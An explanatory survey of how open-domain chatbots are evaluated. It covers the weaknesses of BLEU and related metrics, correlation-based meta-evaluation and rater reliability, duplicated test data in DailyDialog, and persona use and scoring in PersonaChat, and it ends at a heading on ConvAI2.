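# Evaluating open-domain dialogue generation: DailyDialog, PersonaChat and the limits of automatic metrics

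## Why chat is hard to score, and how a metric is tested

Open-domain dialogue, also called chit-chat, is conversation on any subject with no task to complete. An open-domain dialogue system is a program that supplies one side of it. The turns before a reply are its context. In a dataset of recorded conversations, the reply that a person wrote after each context is the reference, against which a system's reply is compared. A metric is a formula or a model that gives a reply a number, and for years researchers compared chat systems mostly by such numbers. BLEU counts how many of a reply's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) also occur in the reference, and distinct-n measures how varied the n-grams in a system's replies are, both without human judgments of quality.

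A system that books flights is much easier to score than one that chats, because chat leaves no database to inspect. In *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, a conversation scores 1 if the final database is identical to the single correct outcome and the system has told the customer everything necessary, and 0 otherwise. The wording hardly matters, and two systems can reach the same booking in quite different ways. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) still uses this kind of check for its airline tasks.

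### One context, many good replies

Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give the example of two friends planning an evening. One asks what to do tonight and the other suggests a movie. In the recorded reply, which serves as the reference, the first friend turns the idea down and asks for something active. A system instead replies, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" This is a fine reply to a friend, but it shares no words with the reference, so its BLEU score is 0.

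Even a perfect comparison of meanings would result in a low score for the system, just as counting words does, because one reply accepts the invitation and the other refuses it. The score is low because there is only one reference, although many different replies would do. Researchers call this the one-to-many problem.

DailyDialog, one of the two datasets used in much of this research, has the same problem. In one of its conversations, a caller tells the emergency line about a break-in, and the recorded reply asks when it happened. Asking whether anyone is hurt would serve just as well. In *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers write four more replies to each of 6,740 contexts from the dataset's test portion. Other workers judged a sample covering 100 contexts and rated 92%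 of the new replies appropriate or very appropriate, against 95% of the recorded ones, so there is little reason to treat the recorded reply as the right one.

Gupta and colleagues also scored newly written human replies as if they came from a system. On BLEU-2, which compares single words and word pairs, the human replies scored 0.051 against the single reference, below three of the four systems. With several references per context, the human replies scored 0.164 and the best system scored 0.106. The workers were told to make their replies diverse, which may have pushed some of them away from the obvious answer, but a metric that ranks human replies below those of 2019 systems is flawed. The size of the error also varies by context. Gupta and colleagues point out that "Would you like to dance?" has fewer natural answers than "What did you do yesterday?"

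In more recent work, systems have to produce the range of good replies themselves. For *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs* (2025), native speakers read sets of five replies to the same context and counted how many in each set differed in meaning and how many fitted the conversation.

### Checking a metric against people

If the reference cannot settle what a good reply is, researchers have to rely on people's opinions, and they test a metric by how well it reproduces them. This is called meta-evaluation. Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, define a metric as a function that takes a context, a reply and a reference and returns a score. A reference-free metric uses only the context and the reply. Researchers usually take an existing dialogue dataset, train one or more systems on it, have them reply to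 contexts they have not seen, and ask people to rate the replies. The metric then scores the same replies, and the test result is the correlation between its scores and the human ratings.

This procedure needs existing conversations, and researchers repeatedly used DailyDialog, which contains written conversations about everyday life, and PersonaChat, in which each speaker plays an assigned character. They trained many of their metrics, as well as their chat systems, on these two datasets. By 2021, five of the ten rated collections that Yeh and colleagues assembled came from one or the other.

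Liu and colleagues used this procedure in a small experiment. They gave 25 volunteers from a computer science department 20 contexts with five replies each, and asked them to rate every reply from 1 to 5. A person had written one of the five replies, systems had generated three, and the other was a random line from elsewhere in the data. The volunteers did this once for Twitter chat and once for technical-support conversations. BLEU and similar metrics correlated weakly with the ratings on Twitter and not at all on technical support.

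A metric's correlation with human ratings depends on which replies are scored. Random lines are easy to tell from human replies, so a collection with plenty of both will inflate the correlation. If every reply is competent, the metric has to make much finer distinctions. A high correlation on one set of replies may therefore not carry over to better systems.

Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024), in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, object on these grounds to most existing rated collections, whose replies come from systems far weaker than current ones. They had three colleagues rate 100 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, a large language model from OpenAI. None of the three found a fluency fault in any dialogue. Because the fluency ratings do not vary, their correlation with a metric's scores is undefined.

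### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and three versions are common. Pearson's measures how close the points lie to a straight line. For each reply, it multiplies the human score's difference from the average human score by the metric score's difference from the average metric score. It then divides the sum of these products by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. Spearman's applies the same calculation to ranks instead of raw scores. Kendall's takes the number of pairs of replies that people and the metric put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. A common variant, tau-b, adjusts the divisor for ties, which are frequent when people rate on a five-point scale.

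Suppose people rate four replies 1, 2, 4 and 5, and a metric gives the same replies 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The order is identical, so Spearman is 1.0. Kendall is also 1.0, since all six pairs agree. For Pearson, the ratings differ from their average of 3 by −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the metric's scores differ from their average of 0.3 by −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and 0.6. Multiplying each reply's two differences and adding the results gives 1.9. The squared differences add up to 10 for the ratings and 0.5 for the metric, so Pearson is 1.9 / √(10 × 0.5), or about 0.85. It is below 1 because the metric's scores don't rise in proportion to the ratings, most visibly in the jump from 0.2 to 0.9 where the ratings rise only from 4 to 5.

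Swapping the metric's two middle scores lowers Spearman to 0.8, Kendall to 0.67 and Pearson to 0.76. Because the same mistake affects each coefficient differently, a Kendall value in one paper can't be compared directly with a Spearman value in another. The appropriate coefficient depends on the use. Picking the better of two replies requires only the right order, while averaging scores over a whole test set also requires sensible spacing between them.

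### Turns, dialogues and systems

What each point represents also matters. At the turn level, each point is one reply. At the dialogue level, each point is a whole conversation with its own rating, which can reflect faults that no single reply reveals, such as a speaker contradicting an earlier turn. At the system level, each point is one system, with its average rating paired with its average metric score.

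Researchers usually want to know which of several chatbots is better, and testing a metric at the system level comes closest to answering that. Averaging also cancels much of a metric's random error, so a metric that judges single replies poorly may still rank systems well. However, a system-level test has very few data points. With ten systems, an observed Pearson correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89 by the usual approximation, so the metric could be anything from useless to excellent.

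A single outlying system can distort the correlation even more. If nine systems' metric scores are uncorrelated with their ratings, adding a tenth that lies five standard deviations below the others' mean on both raises the correlation from 0 to about 0.71. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, repeat an earlier warning about such outliers and add that a high correlation may be due to chance in one round of rating, in which case a second round would not reproduce it.

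Measured intervals are as wide as these calculations suggest. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) reports an interval from −0.09 to 0.84 for the system-level correlation of a metric that counts shared word pairs, on a well-known collection of rated summaries.

Rated chat collections often have fewer than ten systems. Yeh and colleagues used collections with between two and 20. With two systems, the correlation can only be 1 or −1 unless there is a tie. On one two-system collection from DailyDialog, BLEU had a correlation of 1 and METEOR, a closely related metric, had −1. On a PersonaChat collection with four systems, the trained metric BERT-RUBER had a Pearson correlation of 0.958 and a Spearman correlation of 0.2. Neither figure is strong evidence of how BERT-RUBER would rank a fifth system.

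In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested how well each kind of correlation distinguishes between metrics. They compared 32 metrics in pairs and computed, for each pair, how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if the two metrics were equally good. For ratings of overall quality on PersonaChat replies, this probability averaged 0.375 with system-level Spearman and 0.092 with Spearman over all individual replies pooled. Pooling has the drawback of mixing differences between systems with differences between replies to the same context, but it provides far more data for comparing metrics.

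### How far raters agree, and the ceiling this sets

The human ratings in the correlation are noisy too. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, takes the share of cases on which they agree, subtracts the share expected by chance, and divides by one minus that chance share. Two raters who agree on 70% of replies where chance would give 40% have a kappa of 0.5. Liu and colleagues dropped two of their 25 volunteers for values below 0.2, and the median was about 0.55. Gupta and colleagues applied the same cut-off to crowd workers, and the remaining workers averaged 0.43. Both values are usually labelled moderate agreement.

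Raters who agree only moderately with each other can still produce a reliable average. When Liu and colleagues randomly split their raters into two groups, the two groups' ratings had a Spearman correlation of about 0.95. Careless volunteers therefore cannot explain BLEU's weak results in that study.

The reliability that matters is that of the average rating, meaning the share of its variation that comes from real differences between replies rather than rater noise. If one rater has reliability ρ, the average of k similar raters has reliability kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). In *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how to represent word meaning, single raters had reliabilities of about 0.25 to 0.40, and averages of eight raters reached 0.72 to 0.84, as the formula predicts. Chat studies often use fewer than eight raters. With three raters, each with a reliability of one third, the average has a reliability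 of 0.6.

The reliability of human ratings limits how strongly any metric can correlate with them. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives this limit from a hypothetical perfect metric, which gives each reply the average rating that such raters would give it. The observed rating is this true score plus noise. Since the noise is unrelated to the true score, the covariance of true and observed scores equals the variance of the true scores. Dividing that covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which is the square root of true variance over observed variance, or the square root of the reliability. With reliability 0.6, even the perfect metric can be expected to reach only √0.6, or about 0.77. A weaker metric's correlation shrinks by the same factor, so one that correlates with the true scores at 0.5 can be expected to correlate with the observed ratings at about 0.39. In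 a small sample, a metric can exceed the limit by chance.

The same derivation shows that the correlation between two independent rounds of rating should equal the reliability, so the rule can be checked. Cumlin split the ratings in two collections of speech recordings into halves. The predicted correlations between halves were 0.80 and 0.28, and the measured correlations matched to two decimals. In the second collection, even a perfect predictor would correlate at only about 0.53 with the averages of half the ratings.

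Published agreement figures need care before they go into this formula. Mendonça and colleagues report agreement of 0.65 to 0.74 among their three raters, measured as the correlation between each rater's scores and the average. If that average includes the rater's own score, as their description suggests, three people rating at random would still reach about 0.58.

High reliability also does not show that the ratings are right. If all the raters favour long replies, that preference becomes part of the "true" score, and a metric that rewards length will do well.

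The ceiling also depends on how much the replies differ in quality. When they are similar, the real differences shrink, but the raters' noise may stay just as large. In Cumlin's speech data, the ceiling was 0.95 for all recordings and 0.82 for only the clean ones. Rating today's fluent chatbots will probably take more people per reply than rating the systems of 2016 did.

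## DailyDialog: what it contains and what a score on it means

DailyDialog is a collection of 13,118 short English conversations about everyday life. Li, Su and colleagues (2017) scraped them from websites where learners of English practise dialogue. They removed duplicates, dropped conversations with three or more speakers and ran an automatic spelling corrector over the rest. The average conversation has 7.9 turns, and the average turn has 14.6 tokens (words and punctuation marks).

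They then split the conversations at random into 11,118 for training, 1,000 for validation (comparing settings during development) and 1,000 for testing. To test a chat system, researchers usually cut each conversation into pairs of a context and a reply, so that every turn after the first serves once as a reply. The *Dataset Card for DailyDialog* on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, lists 7,740 turns in the test conversations, which makes 6,740 test pairs. Gupta and colleagues collected extra replies for these contexts. A BLEU score on DailyDialog normally measures how closely a system's replies match the 6,740 recorded ones.

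### The labels

Three annotators with a good knowledge of dialogue and communication theory gave each turn two labels. One is a dialogue act, which describes what the speaker is doing. Turns that give information make up 45.2% of the total and questions 28.6%. Directives (16.8%) are mainly requests, instructions and suggestions. Commissives (9.4%) are mainly offers and responses to directives, such as agreeing to a plan.

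Each turn also has an emotion label. Li and colleagues used the six emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman considered universal (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) and added a class called "other", which holds 85,572 turns, or 83% of the total. Happiness accounts for 12.5%, and the remaining five emotions together for 4.4%. The paper gives a count of 74 for fear, probably a misprint for 174, which fits both the paper's percentages and the total number of turns. Later work treats "other" as the absence of emotion. *Emotion Recognition in Conversation using Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2022) lists it as "No Emotion", and *ECO Decoding* (2025), a study of how to steer replies towards a chosen emotion or dialogue act, excludes it and uses 15,849 examples.

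With classes this uneven, a program that answers "other" every time is right on 83% of turns. Li and colleagues also measured how often a reply picked by a search system had the same emotion label as the recorded reply, though they doubted the value of this measure. The labels matched between 72% and 74% of the time, but because of the same imbalance, two turns drawn at random from the dataset would match about 71% of the time.

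The annotators' agreement is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues give a single figure, 78.9%, without saying whether it covers acts, emotions or both. If it is the share of matching act labels, chance agreement would be about 32% and Cohen's kappa about 0.69. For emotion labels, chance agreement would be about 71% and kappa only 0.28. The emotion labels may therefore be much less reliable than 78.9% suggests.

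### Scripted talk, tied to a scene

Vanel, Ramos Vela and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Emotional Response Generation*, describe the conversations as scripted dialogues for language teaching, and therefore expect the speakers' emotions and acts to follow accepted social norms, mainly those of the English-speaking world. In a typical example from Li and colleagues, one speaker dreads driving to a meeting in rush-hour traffic. The other sympathises, suggests breathing deeply and asks whether anything else is wrong. The first speaker mentions a second worry, accepts the advice about it and says thanks.

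In 18.3% of DailyDialog's conversations, a speaker answers a question and then asks a new one, and in 9.2% a speaker responds to a suggestion with a counter-suggestion. Li and colleagues found that 28% end with a happy turn, but only 113 of the 13,118 move from a negative emotion to a positive one.

Most conversations also belong to a particular scene, such as a customer and a salesman in a shop or two students comparing plans for the summer. Some scenes involve a task, as when a hotel guest wants the bill ready by the morning or a shopper wants fresh fruit. DailyDialog is therefore not pure chit-chat by the strict definition, although it does not record whether the tasks were completed.

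Li and colleagues chose this material partly because posts on Twitter and its Chinese counterpart Weibo are noisy and informal. A system can therefore do well on DailyDialog without having to handle the slang and fragments of ordinary online chat. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting*, also found that no speaker in the test conversations takes two turns in a row. Because conversations last only about eight turns, the dataset cannot be used to test whether a system remembers something from fifty turns earlier.

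DailyDialog also covers topics unevenly. Li and colleagues sorted the conversations into ten topics, and three of them (relationships, ordinary life and work) account for 76%. *Towards Robustness and Diversity* (2024) reports that the training set has 3,733 conversations about relationships, 109 about politics and 44 about culture and education, while the test set has 13 about politics and seven about culture and education. A system could fail on all 20 of those test conversations and its average score would barely change.

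### The first baselines

Li and colleagues trained three kinds of reply generator on the new dataset. Seq2Seq uses one neural network to encode the context and another to produce the reply word by word. A second model adds attention, which lets the reply network use individual words of the context. HRED encodes each turn separately and then combines the turns. They also pre-trained a copy of each model on three million three-turn exchanges from OpenSubtitles, a collection of film subtitles, before training it on DailyDialog.

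The DailyDialog paper scored the generators by BLEU and by perplexity, which is lower, and therefore better, when a model gives the recorded reply a higher probability. The loss for each token of that reply is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and perplexity is e raised to the average loss. Seq2Seq's average loss of 4.024 gives a perplexity of about 56, the same uncertainty as choosing among 56 equally likely tokens.

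The DailyDialog paper also tests retrieval systems. These search the training conversations for a context similar to the current one and return the reply that followed it, rather than writing a new one.

| System | Perplexity | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 55.94 | 0.146 | 0.006 |
| Seq2Seq with attention | 56.59 | 0.134 | 0.006 |
| HRED | 59.24 | 0.174 | 0.009 |
| Seq2Seq, pre-trained | 35.01 | 0.120 | 0.005 |
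| Seq2Seq with attention, pre-trained | 35.42 | 0.136 | 0.004 |
| HRED, pre-trained | 37.65 | 0.026 | 0.000 |
| Retrieval by word embeddings | – | 0.207 | 0.150 |
| Retrieval by text features | – | 0.258 | 0.194 |
| Text features, re-ranked by act | – | 0.204 | 0.181 |
| Text features, re-ranked by act and emotion | – | 0.190 | 0.164 |

Pre-training on film subtitles improved Seq2Seq's perplexity from 55.94 to 35.01 but lowered its BLEU-2 from 0.146 to 0.120. HRED's BLEU-2 fell sharply, and only the attention model's held steady. Pre-training therefore seems to help if judged by perplexity but mostly to hurt if judged by BLEU. The two metrics also disagreed without pre-training, when HRED had the worst perplexity of the three models but the best BLEU.

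The scores can diverge because perplexity measures how well the model predicts each word of the recorded reply given the words before it, while BLEU evaluates a whole reply that the model produces by itself. Li and colleagues suspected that film dialogue differs too much from everyday conversation, and their sample replies fit that explanation. In one test context, a hotel guest asks for the bill by ten in the morning and the clerk promises it. The recorded reply is "Thank you." Two of the pre-trained models produced "how long will it take to get there?" The attention model without pre-training produced "all right, sir", which suits the scene better, although it sounds like the clerk speaking and it was the guest's turn.

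The gap between retrieval and generation is far larger than any gap among the generators. The retrieval systems reached a BLEU-4 of 0.15 to 0.19, and no generator reached 0.01. Retrieval scores also fell much less as the n-grams got longer. From BLEU-2 to BLEU-4, retrieval by text features lost a quarter of its score and Seq2Seq lost 96%. A reply rarely matches four words in a row unless it copies much of the reference.

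Retrieved replies were sometimes poor. After someone explained the way to a Holiday Inn, the text-feature system returned a line about mangoes on sale. When Li and colleagues re-ranked the results to favor training contexts with the same sequence of dialogue acts, the system returned a sensible question about how long the walk would take. Over the whole test set, however, this re-ranking lowered BLEU-4 from 0.194 to 0.181.

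### Training data in the test set

A test should use conversations the system has not seen, and Li and colleagues believed theirs did. They said they could not measure how often a retrieval system finds the exact recorded reply, because the test replies did not occur in the training data.

Wen, Luo and Mou (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets*, showed that many of them do. They treated each utterance as a bag of words, ignoring order, and defined the overlap ratio of two utterances u and v as

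R(u, v) = 2|u ∩ v| / (|u| + |v|),

where |u| is the number of words in u and |u ∩ v| is the number the two have in common. The ratio is 0 when they share no words and 1 when they contain the same words.

Wen, Luo and Mou compared each test pair with every training pair. For each comparison, they computed the ratio separately for the context and the reply and kept the lower of the two, so that two conversations that both begin with "hello" would not count as duplicates if they continued differently. They took the highest result across all training pairs as the test pair's overlap with the training data.

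In one of their examples, the training context is "Do you have a fever?" and the test context is "Do you have an airsickness?" Each has five words and they share three, so the ratio is 6/10, or 0.6. The replies have seven and eight words and share five, so their ratio is 10/15, or about 0.67. The pair's overlap is the lower of the two ratios, 0.6, and the exchanges are only loosely alike. At 0.8, the examples are practically copies. One test pair differs from a training pair only in the speaker marks "A ::" and "B ::", left over from a web page.

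By this measure, 23.15% of DailyDialog's test pairs, or about 1,560 of the 6,740, are identical to a training pair. Wen, Luo and Mou think this is probably because different websites for learners share teaching material. Li and colleagues removed duplicates but evidently missed much of this overlap. They list spelling correction after duplicate removal, which may have contributed, since two copies that differed only in a misspelling would become identical after the check for duplicates.

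Wen, Luo and Mou measured the effect by training T5-small, a small pre-trained language model, and scoring it on the test set with and without the pairs whose overlap exceeded 0.8. BLEU-2, here on a scale of 0 to 100, was about 34 on the full set and about 8 without those pairs, so most of the score on the full set came from pairs the model had memorised.

One output clearly shows the memorisation. Given only "Nice to see you, Patrick," the model replied, "Bob! I hear your team won the match." Nothing in the greeting indicates that the speaker is called Bob or that there had been a match. The exchange appears in both the training and test data, and the reply received a perfect BLEU score of 100.

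Memorising also takes time, so the benefit depends on how long researchers train the model. On OpenSubtitles, where 34.49% of test pairs were identical to training pairs, BLEU-2 was still rising after 1,000 passes through the data, and few researchers train that long. Two papers from 2021 reported BLEU-2 scores of 9.8 and 32.6 on OpenSubtitles, and Wen, Luo and Mou point out that such scores may depend mainly on when training stopped.

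Duplicates may also explain the high retrieval scores of 2017, although this is an inference that Wen, Luo and Mou did not test. A search for similar contexts would rank an identical one at or near the top, and its reply would be the reference itself. If a fifth of the retrieved replies were exact copies and the others had nothing in common with their references, about 20% of n-grams would match at every length, and BLEU-4 would be close to 0.2. That is near the observed range of 0.15 to 0.19, and it would account for the slow decline from BLEU-2 to BLEU-4. Stock phrases that recur across language lessons probably also contributed. The generators of 2017 were small networks that Li and colleagues trained for at most 60 passes, and the networks' low scores suggest that they had not memorised much.

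The same problem can affect studies that test metrics. If a chat system answers a DailyDialog context with a memorised human reply, people will probably rate the reply highly and it will get the maximum BLEU score, which makes BLEU look more accurate than it is. Memorised replies may also help explain why Gupta and colleagues' human replies scored lower than most of the systems on BLEU-2. A system trained on the original data can reproduce a recorded reply, while a crowd worker has to write a new one. Extra references, as in DailyDialog++, which according to *DRE* (2025) gives each context five suitable replies, ease the one-to-many problem but do not by themselves remove copied contexts.

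### Counting whole conversations

Wen, Zhang and Tan counted the copies differently, in a study of how well models forecast changes of emotion. They computed a hash of each conversation's full text, a short code that in practice matches only when the texts are identical, and searched the training set for matches to each test and validation conversation. They found matches for 134 of the 1,000 test conversations and 101 of the 1,000 validation conversations. Across three other emotion-labelled collections, they found one copied test conversation in total.

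Their share for the test set is 13.4%, well below the 23.15% of Wen, Luo and Mou, because a whole conversation has to match. If a website changes one word in the middle of an eight-turn dialogue, the hash no longer matches and the conversation does not count as a duplicate. But if each context is a single turn, the dialogue contains seven context-reply pairs, and the five that don't include the altered turn are still identical to training pairs. Short routine exchanges, such as thanks followed by "you're welcome", also produce identical pairs in unrelated conversations.

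The count of duplicated conversations is higher if near-copies are included. Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Aware Abbreviation Expansion Using Large Language Models*, used DailyDialog to test a typing aid for people with severe motor impairments. They removed 228 test conversations as duplicates of training ones and kept 823 of the 1,000 validation conversations. Since only 134 test conversations match exactly, at least 94 of the 228 must be near-copies. Removing only exact matches, as Wen, Zhang and Tan did, therefore leaves many near-copies of training conversations in the test set.

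### The cleaned split

Wen, Luo and Mou cleaned the whole dataset and divided it again rather than delete every copied test pair, which would shrink the test set and make its scores noisier. They compared each conversation with all the others and, if its overlap with another exceeded a threshold, deleted it and kept the one it most resembled. Because a dialogue can have several copies, they repeated this until nothing more needed removing. They then made new training, validation and test sets, cut the conversations into pairs and deleted any remaining identical pairs, which were mostly routine exchanges.

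With one turn of context, the cleaned version has 60,005 training, 6,594 validation and 6,955 test pairs, compared with 76,052, 7,069 and 6,740 in the original. It has about 18% fewer pairs overall. Nearly all of the reduction is in the training set, and the test set is slightly larger.

Scores on the cleaned data are low and close together. With one turn of context, the pre-trained models T5-small and GPT-2 had BLEU-2 scores of 8.74 and 7.67, while an LSTM, an older type of network with no pre-training, had 6.56. Wen, Luo and Mou note that comparable advances in machine translation raised BLEU from 20.9 to 30.9. They suspect that the difference comes from the uncertainty of dialogue itself.

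The order of the systems changed too. AdaLabel and DialogBERT, both from 2021, scored 6.72 and 5.42, below GPT-2, although their developers had reported better results than standard models on overlapping data. Wen, Luo and Mou attribute most of this discrepancy to the duplicates. The comparison is less direct for DialogBERT, which sampled words at random from its predicted probabilities while the other models always chose the most likely word. Still, a lead of a point or two on the original split is weak evidence that one system converses better than another.

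A score on the cleaned split also can't be compared with one on the original, since the test conversations are different. The new test portion comes from the whole dataset, so it probably contains many conversations from the old training portion. Training a chat system or a metric on the original training data and testing it on the cleaned test data may therefore bring back the overlap that the cleaning removed.

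*Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation* (2022) adopted the cleaned version within months, citing the overlap. More recent practice varies. *ECO Decoding* uses a selection that matches neither version in size. Wen, Zhang and Tan keep the original split but delete exact copies from its validation and test portions. Leong and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Prompt Chaining to Improve Open-Domain Dialogue Generation*, take DailyDialog from Hugging Face and mention neither the duplicates nor the cleaned version. TensorFlow's *daily dialog*, a catalogue entry for a Hugging Face copy, lists 11,118, 1,000 and 1,000 conversations, the same sizes as the 2017 original. A researcher who loads that copy without checking it almost certainly gets the duplicates.

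The omission matters less for Leong and Lee than it would have for a study from 2021. They prompt existing language models with a few examples from DailyDialog's training portion instead of training models on it, and they don't score replies by comparing them with the recorded ones. But current language models learn from enormous amounts of web text, and DailyDialog's conversations came from public websites, so a model may already have seen test conversations. Splitting the dataset differently would not rule that out.

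## PersonaChat: persona consistency, prediction scores and human preference

DailyDialog does not record who its speakers are, so a system trained on it has no consistent answer when someone asks whether it has children. PersonaChat gives every speaker a persona, a short list of sentences describing a character to play. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues built the dataset, described in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018), because chat systems of the time showed no consistent personality, forgot earlier turns and often defaulted to replies like "I don't know."

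### Personas, rewritten personas and conversations

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, first invented 1,155 personas of about five short sentences each. One character loves the beach, has a father with a car dealership, has just had a manicure, is on a diet and likes horses best. Zhang and colleagues kept 100 personas for validation and 100 for testing, so the characters in the test conversations do not appear in the training conversations. DailyDialog's random split does not guarantee a similar separation between training and test data.

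Other workers then rewrote each persona sentence as a related fact about the same person, so a person on a diet became one who needs to lose weight. The entry form flagged any reused content word, so a father who worked for Ford could become a dad in the car industry but not a dad employed by Ford. Researchers can use these rewritten personas to check whether a system uses the meaning of its persona or only matches words between the persona and a reply.

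Finally, pairs of workers who did not know each other chatted by text. Each worker received one of the original personas at random and did not see the partner's. Zhang and colleagues asked them to chat naturally and get to know each other. In an early trial, the workers talked too much about their own characters, so the researchers added an instruction to ask questions as well as answer them. Messages could have at most 15 words, and the software rejected messages that copied the persona. The resulting dataset contains 10,907 conversations with 162,064 messages, or about 15 per conversation.

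A good score on PersonaChat shows that a system can use a ready-made persona in a conversation between strangers getting acquainted. In *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (2019), Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, who ran a competition on the data, call this a meet-and-greet task with shallow topics. In one conversation, a speaker keeps returning to *Game of Thrones*, but a system could imitate either speaker without knowing anything about the series. The dataset also can't show whether a system remembers a partner from one day to the next, because each conversation is separate.

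### Perplexity, F1 and hits@1

Zhang and colleagues tested how well a system predicts the next recorded message from the conversation so far, with or without the persona. One of their measures is perplexity, as for the DailyDialog baselines. In symbols, for a recorded reply with the tokens w₁ to wₘ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/m) Σ log p(wᵢ | context, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ).

Dinan and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign and the exponential, which would make every value zero or negative. Their published scores, such as 16.28, are consistent with the standard formula. Retrieval systems do not assign probabilities to words, so they have no perplexity.

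Word F1 compares the system's reply with the recorded one. Precision is the share of the words in the system's reply that also occur in the recorded reply, and recall is the share of the recorded reply's words that occur in the system's. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the two replies have a and b words and share k of them, F1 is 2k / (a + b), the same formula that Wen, Luo and Mou used to find duplicates in DailyDialog. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026) gives two examples of misleading scores. In the first, the recorded reply is "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year." A system reply that only changes "Yes" to "No" shares eight of the nine words and has an F1 of 0.89, although it contradicts the speaker. In the second, the recorded speaker enjoys visiting Disney World annually, and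 the system says that it goes there every year and that this is its favorite trip. The system's reply means much the same as the recorded one but has an F1 of 0.

For hits@1, the system has to pick the recorded reply out of a list that also contains 19 distractors, which are random messages from other conversations. With N test contexts cᵢ, recorded replies rᵢ, distractors dᵢⱼ and a system that gives each candidate a score s,

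hits@1 = (1/N) × the number of contexts for which s(cᵢ, rᵢ) is higher than every s(cᵢ, dᵢⱼ).

Random guessing would score 1/20, or 0.05. This measure avoids much of the one-to-many problem, because a random message rarely suits the context. But that also makes the wrong candidates easy to reject, and the system never has to write a reply. A persona makes the choice even easier, because if it mentions four children, a reply about four children is probably the right one.

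### What a persona did to scores and ratings

For the human evaluation, Zhang and colleagues repeated their data-collection set-up but replaced one of the two partners with a program, without the workers' knowledge. After each conversation, the workers rated their partner's fluency, engagingness and consistency from 1 to 5. They then saw two personas, the partner's own and a random one, and guessed which belonged to the partner. Random guessing would be right half the time. Each system had 100 conversations.

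The table combines these ratings with the automatic scores for the original personas. The generative systems write a reply word by word. The key-value memory network is a ranking system that replies with a message from the training conversations.

| System | Persona given | Perplexity | hits@1 | Fluency | Engagingness | Consistency | Persona detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq (generative) | No | 38.08 | 0.092 | 3.17 | 3.18 | 2.98 | 0.51 |
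| Profile memory (generative) | Yes | 34.54 | 0.125 | 3.08 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 0.72 |
| Key-value memory (ranking) | No | – | 0.349 | 3.81 | 3.88 | 3.36 | 0.59 |
| Key-value memory (ranking) | Yes | – | 0.511 | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 0.81 |
| Human | Yes | – | – | 4.31 | 4.25 | 4.36 | 0.95 |

The key-value network turns the context and each persona sentence into vectors. It adds the persona vectors pᵢ to the context vector q, with larger weights sᵢ for sentences closer to the context: q⁺ = q + Σ sᵢpᵢ. It then finds similar contexts in the training conversations, adds the vectors of the replies that followed them to q⁺, and picks the candidate nearest to the result.

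With the persona, this network's hits@1 rose from 0.349 to 0.511, and workers identified its persona 81% of the time instead of 59%. But its engagingness fell from 3.88 to 3.50. The spread of the ratings implies a standard error of about 0.15 for this difference, so the fall is unlikely to be chance. The rise in consistency, from 3.36 to 3.44, is less than half its standard error. Zhang and colleagues conclude that personas made their systems more consistent but not more engaging. However, the gain in consistency could be due to chance for both kinds of system, and they acknowledge that the raters' high variance obscures subtler differences.

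Engagingness probably fell because the system talked about itself too much, as the workers had done in the early trial. Zhang and colleagues also tried to work out the human partner's persona from the system's messages alone. This was easier when the system had no persona, perhaps because it then responded more to the other person's interests.

The mismatch is milder for the generative systems. The one with a persona had better perplexity and hits@1 than the one without, but they were practically the same in engagingness. Hits@1 did match human judgment in one comparison, with the ranking systems scoring higher than the generative ones on both. Zhang and colleagues point out that they trained the ranking systems to rank, so this explains part of the gap in hits@1. The ranking systems' fluency may also come partly from reusing messages written by people.

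F1 hardly varied among the generative systems, staying between 0.166 and 0.172 across all 13 combinations of model and persona, while perplexity ranged from 34.54 to 41.95.

Most of the gain in hits@1 disappeared with the rewritten personas. The key-value network scored 0.351, almost the same as its 0.349 without a persona. A simple search system that compares words scored 0.214 without a persona, 0.410 with the original and 0.207 with the rewritten one. Evidently, much of the apparent skill with personas was word matching, despite the ban on copying. But the test isn't quite fair, because the workers chatted from the original personas. The rewrite may turn a character who likes basketball into a fan of Michael Jordan, and even a system that fully understands the connection then has less information for predicting the reply.

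Giving the network the partner's persona instead of its own lowered hits@1 to 0.291, below the result with no persona. Zhang and colleagues say this information was of limited use because speakers tend to focus on themselves.

They also compared these systems with ones trained on Twitter messages and film subtitles, which scored only 1.75 to 2.22 for engagingness. The evaluation favored the systems trained on PersonaChat because it placed every system in the situation that PersonaChat records, a first conversation between strangers with assigned personas. The gap in scores may therefore overstate PersonaChat's advantage as training material.

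### ConvAI2: the automatic winner loses with people

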